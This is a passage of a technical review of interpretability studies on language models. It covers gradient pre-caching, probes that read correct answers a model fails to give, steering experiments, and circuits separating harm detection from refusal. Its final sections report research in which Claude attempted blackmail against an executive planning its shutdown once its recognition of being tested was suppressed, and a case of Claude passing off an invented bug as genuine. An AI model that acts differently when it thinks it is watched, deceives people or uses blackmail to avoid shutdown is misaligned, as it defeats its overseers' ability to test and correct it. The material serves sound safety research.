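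$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla(L_i - L_i^{sg})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \nabla(L_j - L_j^{sg})}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{sg}}_{\text{shared}}$$

In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", knowing the sport hardly helps the model predict "plays" after "Jordan", so the direct part does little to train the model to compute the sport at "Jordan". Knowing the sport does help it predict "basketball" after "of". Because a head at "of" reads from the vector at "Jordan", the prediction error at "of" also trains the model to work out the sport at "Jordan", and this is the pre-cached part. The shared part arises because the same weights process every position, so a computation the model learns where it is useful also runs at positions where it isn't.

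Rofin and colleagues tested this with a task in which the first ten tokens are random and the rest repeat the most common of them. The running majority does not help predict the random tokens. They removed pre-caching by blocking gradients between positions, and removed sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. With both removed, probes recovered the running majority much less reliably during the random half. Restoring either one made recovery more reliable. Without pre-caching, the model could not learn a harder task that needs two attention steps in sequence.

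They also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some pieces on the board have no bearing on the next move, because flipping them would leave the legal moves unchanged. The table shows how strongly each part of the gradient pushed the model towards representing the two kinds of square over the course of training, as 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
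|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, and sharing contributes the most. Probes recover these squares better than chance, but less well than the other squares. These figures come from a single training run.

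In small models trained on children's stories, removing pre-caching raised the average prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely affected probes for parts of speech and other syntax. The models evidently need pre-caching for something more complex than syntax.

Retraining a large model to measure these parts would be too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one autoencoder feature at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the predicted probabilities for each later token $j$. The ratio

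$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high for features that mostly affect later tokens. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code or formal structure than those in between. A feature with a high ratio could look unused in any experiment that measures only the next token.

### Flags trained into a language model

Researchers can choose in advance which directions a model uses, instead of searching for them. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 residual dimensions in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. These dimensions serve as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. The model is neither small nor fully understood, but the intended meaning of the flags is known.

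Ye and Cui first trained the model with the correct flags written into every layer. They then stopped writing them in and penalised the model for failing to produce the flags itself. After training, they set the flags by hand while the model answered "Tell me a funny story". It wrote about a dog when the flags for animals and dogs were on, and about an owl and a squirrel when the animals flag was on and the dogs flag was off. When the flags for animals, dogs and programming were all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code.

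Ye and Cui describe the flags as inert and conclude that the model came to rely on them because a second copy of the information would waste space. But the first stage already supplied correct flags, so reading them was directly useful. The evidence of control is also only a few sample texts, with no success rate.

Probes offer some support for the claim about copies. Their average accuracy on the five topics fell from 82.3% in the original model to 71.9% in the other 3,056 dimensions of the trained one. For finance, which had no flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. Probes could still detect programming with 93.2% accuracy, so the training removed only part of the duplicate information. The flags slightly worsened general text prediction, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 11.04 to 11.16. Reserving 128 dimensions raised it to 12.22.

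### Routing that is visible in the design

In a standard transformer, each layer reads the plain sum of everything written before it. Attention residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) credits to the Kimi Team, replace this with a weighted average of earlier outputs:

$$a_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, v_i, \qquad \sum_{i<\ell} \alpha_{\ell,i} = 1$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and a softmax sets the shares $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ for each token. A version that needs fewer resources first sums the outputs within blocks of layers, then takes the average over blocks. Use of the design now extends beyond small experiments, since *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses the block version.

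*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether the shares, which anyone can read during a run, show how information moves between layers. It used two models with 0.6 billion parameters. One was an ordinary model loaded into the new design with preset shares. It gave an average of 84% to the current block whatever the prompt, exactly as the preset formula implies, so its shares contained no information about the prompt.

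The second model had learned its shares in training. Javadov gave it 200 prompts that each listed pairs, such as a name and a colour, and asked for one of the values. He removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining shares to sum to one, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Source | Share read by attention | Effect of removal | Share read by MLPs | Effect of removal |
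|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

In the MLPs, the embedding received less than half the share that the current block did, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current block. Removing the previous block had almost no effect, although it received nearly a tenth of the total. Other sources may have made up for its loss.

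Part of the mismatch arises because the table averages the shares over all layers, while nearly all the damage from removing the embedding occurred in the first third of the network. Even within one layer, a share doesn't show how large a source's vector is or whether the layer responds to what that vector contains. The model chose correctly among four options only 54% of the time, so the pattern may differ in a model that is better at the task.

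## Correct answers that can be read internally but are not given

Several studies report that when a large model gets a question wrong, its internal states often contain the right answer. People sum up this result as "models know more than they say". Researchers who know the right answer can check for it in those states.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer was correct. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. In some groups of trivia questions that Mistral 7B usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. But when a probe trained on one kind of task was tested on another, it rarely outperformed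 a method that used only the output logits, so there seems to be no single signal for truth.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the gap by scoring every candidate answer to a question and calculating the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. It had two correct and four incorrect candidates, which made eight pairs. Scoring answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them ranked three pairs correctly, while scoring them with a probe ranked all eight correctly.

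Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from output probabilities. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe has an advantage, however, because it reads the model's state after the model has processed the question together with a proposed answer, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. When Gekhman and colleagues asked the models whether a proposed answer was true, the probability of "True" also ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did. Part of the apparently hidden knowledge can therefore be accessed by asking the model whether an answer is true.

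### Support for the answer and for its rival

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, avoid this problem by examining the state just before the model begins its answer. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated the selection margin for the correct answer's first token, counting only rival tokens that contain a letter or digit, and treated a negative margin as a failure.

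A failure counts as readable if the correct token scores higher in the middle layers than every decoy. There are up to eight decoys, each the first token of another answer to the same kind of question. The share of failures that were readable was 23% to 42% with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with the tuned lens, and 27% to 31% with a trained probe. With a probe trained on random labels, it was 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates.

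The three methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of them. Some of the trained probe's success could also come from learning which answers are correct more often, without detecting anything about the question. The random-label control doesn't rule this out, because random labels remove that pattern too.

To find out how much extra support the answer needed, Ruscio and Thompson changed the final state. Let $h$ be that state after normalisation and $u_a$ the answer token's unembedding vector, scaled to length 1. The edit is

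$$h' = h + (T - u_a \cdot h)\,u_a$$

where $T$ is the median value of $u_a \cdot h$ on questions the model answered correctly. The edit therefore gives the answer the level of support that is typical of the model's successes.

It usually changes the rival's logit as well, because the two tokens' unembedding vectors are not at right angles. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the rival's is 12, and the edit raises the answer to 13:

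| | Answer | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| After, if the vectors overlap a little | 13 | 12.6 | 0.4 |
| After, if they overlap more | 13 | 13.5 | −0.5 |

The model now selects the correct token with the smaller overlap, but with the larger one the rival gains 1.5 and stays ahead. Researchers can calculate this result before making the edit. The calculation predicted that the rival would stay ahead in 7% to 16% of failures, and almost all the others recovered. This agreement follows from the algebra, so it doesn't explain why the model made the error.

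| Edit | Failures in which the correct token then ranked first |
|---|---|
| Set the answer's support to its typical level | 83% to 92% |
| Set the rival's support to the level typical of rivals in successes | 3% to 8% |
| Both | 86% to 97% |
| Move the same distance in a random direction | Under 1% |

Applying the first edit during generation produced the full correct answer in only 31% to 38% of failures. The edit acts on one token, and several answers may begin with that token. A model pushed to write "San" could continue with "Francisco" when the answer is "San Diego".

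The edit also worked less well in small models from the newer Qwen3 family. It recovered the first token in 47% of failures in the 0.6B model, compared with 85% in the 14B model.

Ruscio and Thompson stress that the edit uses the correct answer, so it can't correct errors unless that answer is already known. The same arithmetic would promote a wrong answer. A high recovery rate therefore shows that more support at the last step would have been enough to produce the correct answer, but not that the model had that answer internally.

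### Readable failures are no easier to correct

Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure where the correct answer could be read with the logit lens with an unreadable failure that had a similar margin. The readable failures recovered 7 to 16 points less often in all eight models, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. They should have recovered more often if a readable answer were one that the model had almost given.

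A stronger rival could explain this. Suppose a readable failure has a logit of 11.5 for the answer and 13.5 for the rival. The margin is −2, as in the earlier example, but raising the answer's logit to 13 no longer puts it ahead. In the Qwen3 models, readable answers did start with more support than unreadable ones at a similar margin. Ruscio and Thompson don't consider the explanation established, partly because the matching was approximate.

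They also tested whether models simply prefer common words. The average final state favoured the wrong token over the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures, and the tokens it favoured tended to be frequent. But removing the direction most associated with frequency recovered the correct token in only 2% to 5% of failures. Removing it reduces the advantage of common words but does not add the support that the correct token lacks.

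The final layer can contain the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test with about 50 candidate values. When the model chose a wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the correct one 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

### The same question in another format

Sometimes a model answers a question correctly in one format and fails in another, for example when the prompt uses "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:". Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such cases per model. They copied the residual stream from the successful prompt into the failing one about three quarters of the way through the network, then ran the remaining layers. The correct token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when they copied from a successful prompt about a different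 question.

The copied state may already contain most of what the model needs to produce the answer, so the result doesn't show where the two runs diverged. To narrow this down, the researchers copied only some components' outputs. Copying MLP outputs in the last quarter of the network restored the correct token in 50% to 90% of cases. Copying attention outputs in the same layers restored it in 24% to 64%, but attention outputs from a different question sometimes worked too, and the difference between the two was statistically clear in only two models. Copying the outputs of components in the middle of the network restored it in 39% to 74%. Support for the answer therefore depends on the prompt's format, and some of the difference between the runs arises before the last layers.

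These figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, whose code normalised the final state twice. For Qwen2.5 3B, the distorted state predicted the model's actual top token only 16% of the time. Ruscio and Thompson had concluded in that version that raising the answer's support almost never worked in Qwen2.5 3B, and that models divided into two types. In the corrected experiments, which also used different prompts, raising the support worked in 91% of that model's failures, and they withdrew the division. They still treat some of the other results for the eight models, including the matched pairs, as provisional because their code linked records by question text, which sometimes repeats.

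In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined only the outputs of much larger models and found that context matters for them too. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked directly. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

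Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model correctly answered all four versions of a question. Two of those versions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. Models answered reversed questions less well than direct ones, but in multiple-choice versions they recognised the right answer equally well for both. This suggests that some answers are available to the output only in certain contexts, rather than hidden from it.

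### Medical hazards that a model doesn't report

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe on its internal states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers describe the difference as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

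The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, whatever threshold is used to separate them. The 45.1% depends on the model's threshold and leaves out the harmless cases, of which the model correctly passed 84.4%. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of all cases correctly, and the model's replies were correct in about 70%.

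Even that gap is partly due to how the researchers scored the replies. A program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Scored with a broader set of phrases, the model flagged 72.9% of the hazards.

The mix of cases also made the probe's task easier. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those contained a hazard. The other half were real patient messages, and only 6% of those contained one. A classifier that could only tell which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of 83% and an accuracy of 80%. The probe's AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, so the probe may have relied mostly on the wording. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that the model had identified which patients were in danger.

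Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways, one of them in a second model, Steerling-8B, which has built-in medical concepts that researchers can adjust. The table gives the best result for each approach, along with a random control:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting relevant concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
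| Adjusting random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction vector at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction vector at layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting the relevant concepts was no better than adjusting random ones. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change to the autoencoder features, but an edit too weak to affect the output would give the same result. Both correction vectors were the difference between the average state on detected hazards and on missed ones, so the two attempts applied the same method at neighbouring layers, and it helped only at high strength.

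At half the best strength, the layer 23 vector corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while a random vector lost six more than it corrected, so the direction has some specific effect. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so they exclude any false alarms the edits added. Even the best edit left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

### A threshold in the wrong place

A model can distinguish two kinds of case internally and still give the same answer to both. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "Yes" every time. An internal probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

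Most of that information had reached the output. If the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" is 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones, the model says "Yes" to all four because every difference is above zero, but a threshold of 4.5 would classify them all correctly. In Qwen3 0.6B, the actual differences separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887 and were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

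Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to internal states. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average difference close to zero, left the order of the conclusions broadly the same, and raised accuracy to about 82%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, so reasoning seems to do more than improve the threshold.

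The threshold also explains much of why accuracy varies with wording. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average difference moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). Sobotka and colleagues found a preference for the letter A in two-action games, which could be the same kind of offset.

In larger models, the probe was only slightly better than the yes/no difference. Its AUROC was 0.010 higher in Qwen3 4B and 0.008 higher in the 8B model. The 8B model failed in another way, giving neither "Yes" nor "No" in 113 of its 1,200 free-text replies. Reading its logits directly with a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 85% to 94%.

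Comparing the probe with the logits shows what kind of correction might work. If both separate the cases well, moving the threshold may be enough. If only the probe does, the information has not reached the difference between the yes and no logits. If neither does, there may be nothing to recover. Villuri and colleagues found this last pattern when Qwen3 0.6B had to check where an ant ended up after four to six moves on a grid. The AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the logits.

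Moving a threshold cannot correct every error. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "Yes" and "No", one order of the options almost exactly reversed its ranking, with an AUROC of 0.03. Some of the probe's success on the logic task came from detecting implausible conclusions, which doesn't require the premises. A probe given only the conclusion reached 0.817. When the invalid conclusions only swapped who did what, that probe fell to 0.592, while one that also had the premises reached 0.915.

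A shifted threshold could account for part of the gap in the medical study, where the choice of search phrases also affected what counted as an alarm. Testing this would require asking the model a yes/no question about each case and comparing the logits for "yes" and "no". A shifted threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared two rankings of answers, and rankings have no threshold.

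Villuri and colleagues found that when their models wrote out conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Their small models often failed by writing fragments, so this result may not apply to short factual answers. Comparing a probe with such text features is still a useful control whenever the probe reads a state after the answer has begun.

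### Steering that changes answers without correcting them

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. Liu calls the wrong answers to these questions "overthinking". A probe distinguished them from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, since always guessing the more common category would have scored 66.7%, and the probe's average accuracy over the two categories was 62.3%.

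Liu tried 29 versions of steering with fixed directions on up to 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Weak edits do not explain this result, because 38% to 56% of answers changed in the three conditions where Liu checked. Steering towards refusal with the same code worked.

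Some edits clearly reduced accuracy. Steering along the direction that separates correct answers from errors in general lowered it by 12.1 points, and projecting out the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points. Projecting out random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu infers that the overthinking signal shares directions with the computation that answers the question, so changing one disturbs the other.

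A simpler reason to expect fixed steering to fail is that it adds the same vector for every question, and that vector can't supply the right answer to each one. Detecting that an answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one either. Ruscio and Thompson's edit recovered the first token so often because it used a different direction for each answer.

An edit can also come too late. In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the text stated a choice, it did so a median of 523 tokens after that point. The researchers steered only the last 12 reasoning tokens, by which time the choice had usually settled.

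Liu had slightly more success with a small neural network that calculated a different edit for each state. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Taking the most common of ten answers raised it by 7.4 points but used ten times as much computation. Liu also used a probe trained to predict correctness to select answers without changing the model's states. Accuracy on the 60% of answers that the probe scored highest was 72.3%, which was 5.5 points higher than on all answers.

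## From recognising a request or a test to acting on it

Chat models learn rules of conduct as well as facts. To decline a dangerous request, a model has to represent the kind of request it has received, and that representation has to change the reply. Researchers can use probes and interventions to examine these two steps separately, as they can for factual answers.

### One topic, four kinds of reply

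Frank measured how well four open chat models detect politically sensitive questions and compared this with how the models answer them. Human reviewers categorised 32 Chinese-language replies from each model to questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A reply could fall into more than one category. The probe accuracies are for topics the probe was not trained on.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal |
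|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The probes did equally well on Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini, yet Qwen2.5 mostly produced propaganda and Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the question. The comparison is imperfect because the probes and the replies were based on different sets of questions. The control prompts were also about other topics, so a probe could score well just by recognising Chinese politics, even if the model didn't represent the subject as sensitive.

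GLM-Z1 9B provides clearer evidence. It answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. It therefore had the facts, and the language of the question affected whether it gave them.

A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model has no policy for a topic, so Frank goes too far in describing another model, Yi-1.5 9B, as detecting the topics without having learned any policy for them. Yi refused none of the English questions and about 6% of the Chinese ones, but Qwen2.5 refused nothing in the table either, and it clearly had a policy. Refusals can also disappear while control of the content remains. Qwen3 8B refused 4 of 16 Chinese questions and two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none, but an automated judge gave the newer models' replies the highest possible score for repeating the Communist Party's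 account. These scores are rough, since automated judges agreed with human labels only 54% to 57% of the time on a related task.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models use separate internal signals to mark a request as harmful and to decline it. They compared the state at the last token of the user's instruction with the state at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting tokens. Both positions can attend to the entire instruction.

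At the end of the instruction, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its state at that position still resembled those for other harmless requests, but its state at the end of the prompt resembled those for requests the model refused. This suggests that the model represented the request as harmless but still refused it.

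Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

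The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusals, because a direction that only promoted refusals would favour "No". The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement, since it may promote the word "No" regardless of that judgement. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether answering "No" should count as refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to produce typical refusal words directly, and that it is an open question whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer.

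Because the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a classifier can read only the harmfulness signal. One such classifier detected unsafe requests about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for that purpose. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model to tie the two directions together, so that representing harm leads more reliably to refusal.

### A trigger head and its amplifiers

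If harm and refusal are separate, some components have to connect them. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for attention heads that do this in Qwen3 8B, using 120 pairs of politically sensitive prompts and matched controls.

In the proposed circuit, the detection signal forms in layers 15 and 16. Head 17 of layer 17 then triggers the push towards refusal. It attends to the sensitive word, whereas on control prompts it attends to punctuation. Heads in layers 22 and 23 amplify the push, although they attend mostly to formatting tokens rather than the sensitive word.

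The trigger head ranks only 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by direct logit attribution, as one would expect of a head that affects the output through other heads.

To measure the head's causal effect, Frank took the model's own answer to the control prompt and calculated how unlikely that text was after each prompt. Let $\ell(p)$ be its average negative log-probability per token after prompt $p$, let $s$ and $c$ be the sensitive and control prompts, and let $h \leftarrow c$ mean that head $h$ receives its activation from the control run. Then

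$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

with each difference averaged over the pairs. For the trigger head, necessity was 1.13% and sufficiency 0.34%. Suppose $\ell$ is 5 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the control. Giving the head its control activation would lower the 5 to about 4.95, and giving it its sensitive activation would raise the 1 to about 1.01. The effect is unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of signs produced a joint result as strong. But it is very small.

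The measure also mixes the model's tendency to refuse with the change of topic. The control answer is about a different topic, so it would be less likely after the sensitive prompt even if the model had no tendency to refuse. A head that only carried the topic could therefore score above zero on both counts. Frank swapped activations for only ten heads, chosen by an earlier screen, so one of the other heads could be a stronger trigger.

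The evidence that later heads depend on the trigger is more direct. When Frank removed it, five of six later heads contributed less to the refusal logits, while the sixth contributed more. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the trigger weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths and 7.7% for the most disruptive of them. Similar arrangements appeared in two other models:

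| Model | Trigger head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These internal effects hardly showed in the models' replies. According to human raters, Phi refused all 33 harmful requests without intervention and 32 when Frank intervened on its trigger head. Intervening on five or seven heads within one layer reduced refusals to 30, too small a difference to rule out chance. In Gemma, intervening on a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29. These tests didn't include Qwen's trigger head.

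Frank concludes that refusal depends on heads in several layers, not on a single head. MLPs also contribute, and in one internal comparison they had larger effects than Qwen's trigger head. Changes in an internal measure of the detection signal didn't predict which of Phi's replies would be refusals. The overall correlation was 0.43, but it fell to −0.09 after Frank removed the average differences between interventions. The second figure is imprecise because nearly all replies under most interventions were refusals.

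### A detection signal that fades unless repeated

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied refusal in Sarvam-30B, an open 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found a harm direction in the middle layers that was nearly the same in all six languages they tested. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal was almost at right angles to this harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer. This fits the separation that Zhao and colleagues found, but it doesn't mean the two signals are causally independent, because a later component can read one direction and write another.

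To test the causal link, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to follow the log-probability of a refusal word through the remaining layers:

| Layer | Without the addition | With the addition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

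They describe the boost as fading within about two layers, but their figures show a slower decline. Nearly all of the boost remained at layer 12 and about a third at layer 14, though none reached the output.

Adding the direction again at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, compared with 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model decides to refuse over the course of writing, not in a single pass.

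But the two tests differ in other ways. Repeating the addition steers the model many times instead of once. The researchers also judged the repeated version by the complete reply and the single version by one word at one position. A refusal word had a log-probability near −38 there, so it was never a realistic candidate, possibly because the model had not yet written its reasoning. Researchers could measure how much of the effect passes through the text by giving the steered reasoning to the unsteered model, as McKenzie and colleagues did with off-topic answers.

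Parts of the last layer also have opposing effects on refusal. Gradient estimates suggest that its MLP adds 9.5 to the refusal word's logit, while its attention heads subtract 8.9. Halving the output of these heads made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 9%. Editing only the heads that the attribution methods had picked out had no clear effect, although many of those replies ended before the model had committed to an answer.

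A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a similar pair of opposing components. This model doesn't write out its reasoning, so the claim that refusal develops during generation is based only on Sarvam-30B.

### Removing signs of a test from Claude

Safety researchers often place models in invented situations to see whether the models would do something harmful. If a model recognises the situation as a test and behaves better as a result, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. To find out whether recognition has this effect, researchers have to alter the model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes too.

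*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In it, Claude manages a company's email and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. As Claude read the emails, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers chose 28 tokens related to tests and invented situations, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the corresponding J-space directions at every position in the middle layers, then compared 180 replies from the altered model with 180 from the intact model. Each set had 30 replies to each of six prompts.

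| | Intact model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies stating that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Blackmail attempts | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the removal made no difference, the chance of all 13 blackmail attempts occurring in the altered runs would be about 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes the replies are independent, which is optimistic with only six prompts. Even so, the removal very probably caused the blackmail.

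It is less certain that the intervention had this effect by stopping Claude from recognising a test. The method itself accounts for part of the fall from 71% to 3%, because removing the directions for "fictional" and "scenario" makes it harder for Claude to say that it is in a fictional scenario, even if it still represents that fact some other way. The content of the reasoning is better evidence. In the intact runs, Claude typically began by identifying a test of its ethics, while in the altered runs it treated the shutdown as real.

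The removed directions may also have functions besides recognising a test. In another case, Gurnee and colleagues saw "fake" in the lens when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to pass off an invented software bug as genuine. Removing "fake" could therefore weaken a model's ability to recognise dishonesty as well as tests. Gurnee and colleagues compared the altered runs with untouched ones. Removing 28 unrelated but equally active directions would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model's activations at all.

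In most of the altered runs, Claude still declined to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons. Its restraint therefore doesn't depend only on recognising a test. The 7% rate is not an estimate of how often Claude would attempt blackmail in real use, because the intervention puts it in states it may never enter there.

### A bookshelf vector with a similar effect

Anthropic has run related tests before releasing its models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, describes suppressing representations of evaluation in staged scenarios and longer audits. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the researchers steered with autoencoder features and with differences between paired sentences, such as ones presenting a scenario as fictional or as real. This steering reduced how often Claude mentioned being tested.

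Anthropic used the approach again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, on tests that included misalignment scenarios, deception and sycophancy. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical essay on the results, reports that misaligned behaviour increased, most of all cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes similar tests on Claude Mythos Preview, including tests for awareness that the model didn't express.

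The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated the steering method on GLM-5, an open model, in a similar blackmail scenario. The team also made control vectors from sentences unrelated to tests, including one from the difference between placing a book on the bottom shelf and placing it on the top shelf. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress awareness of evaluation. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it never did and often said that the situation was a test.

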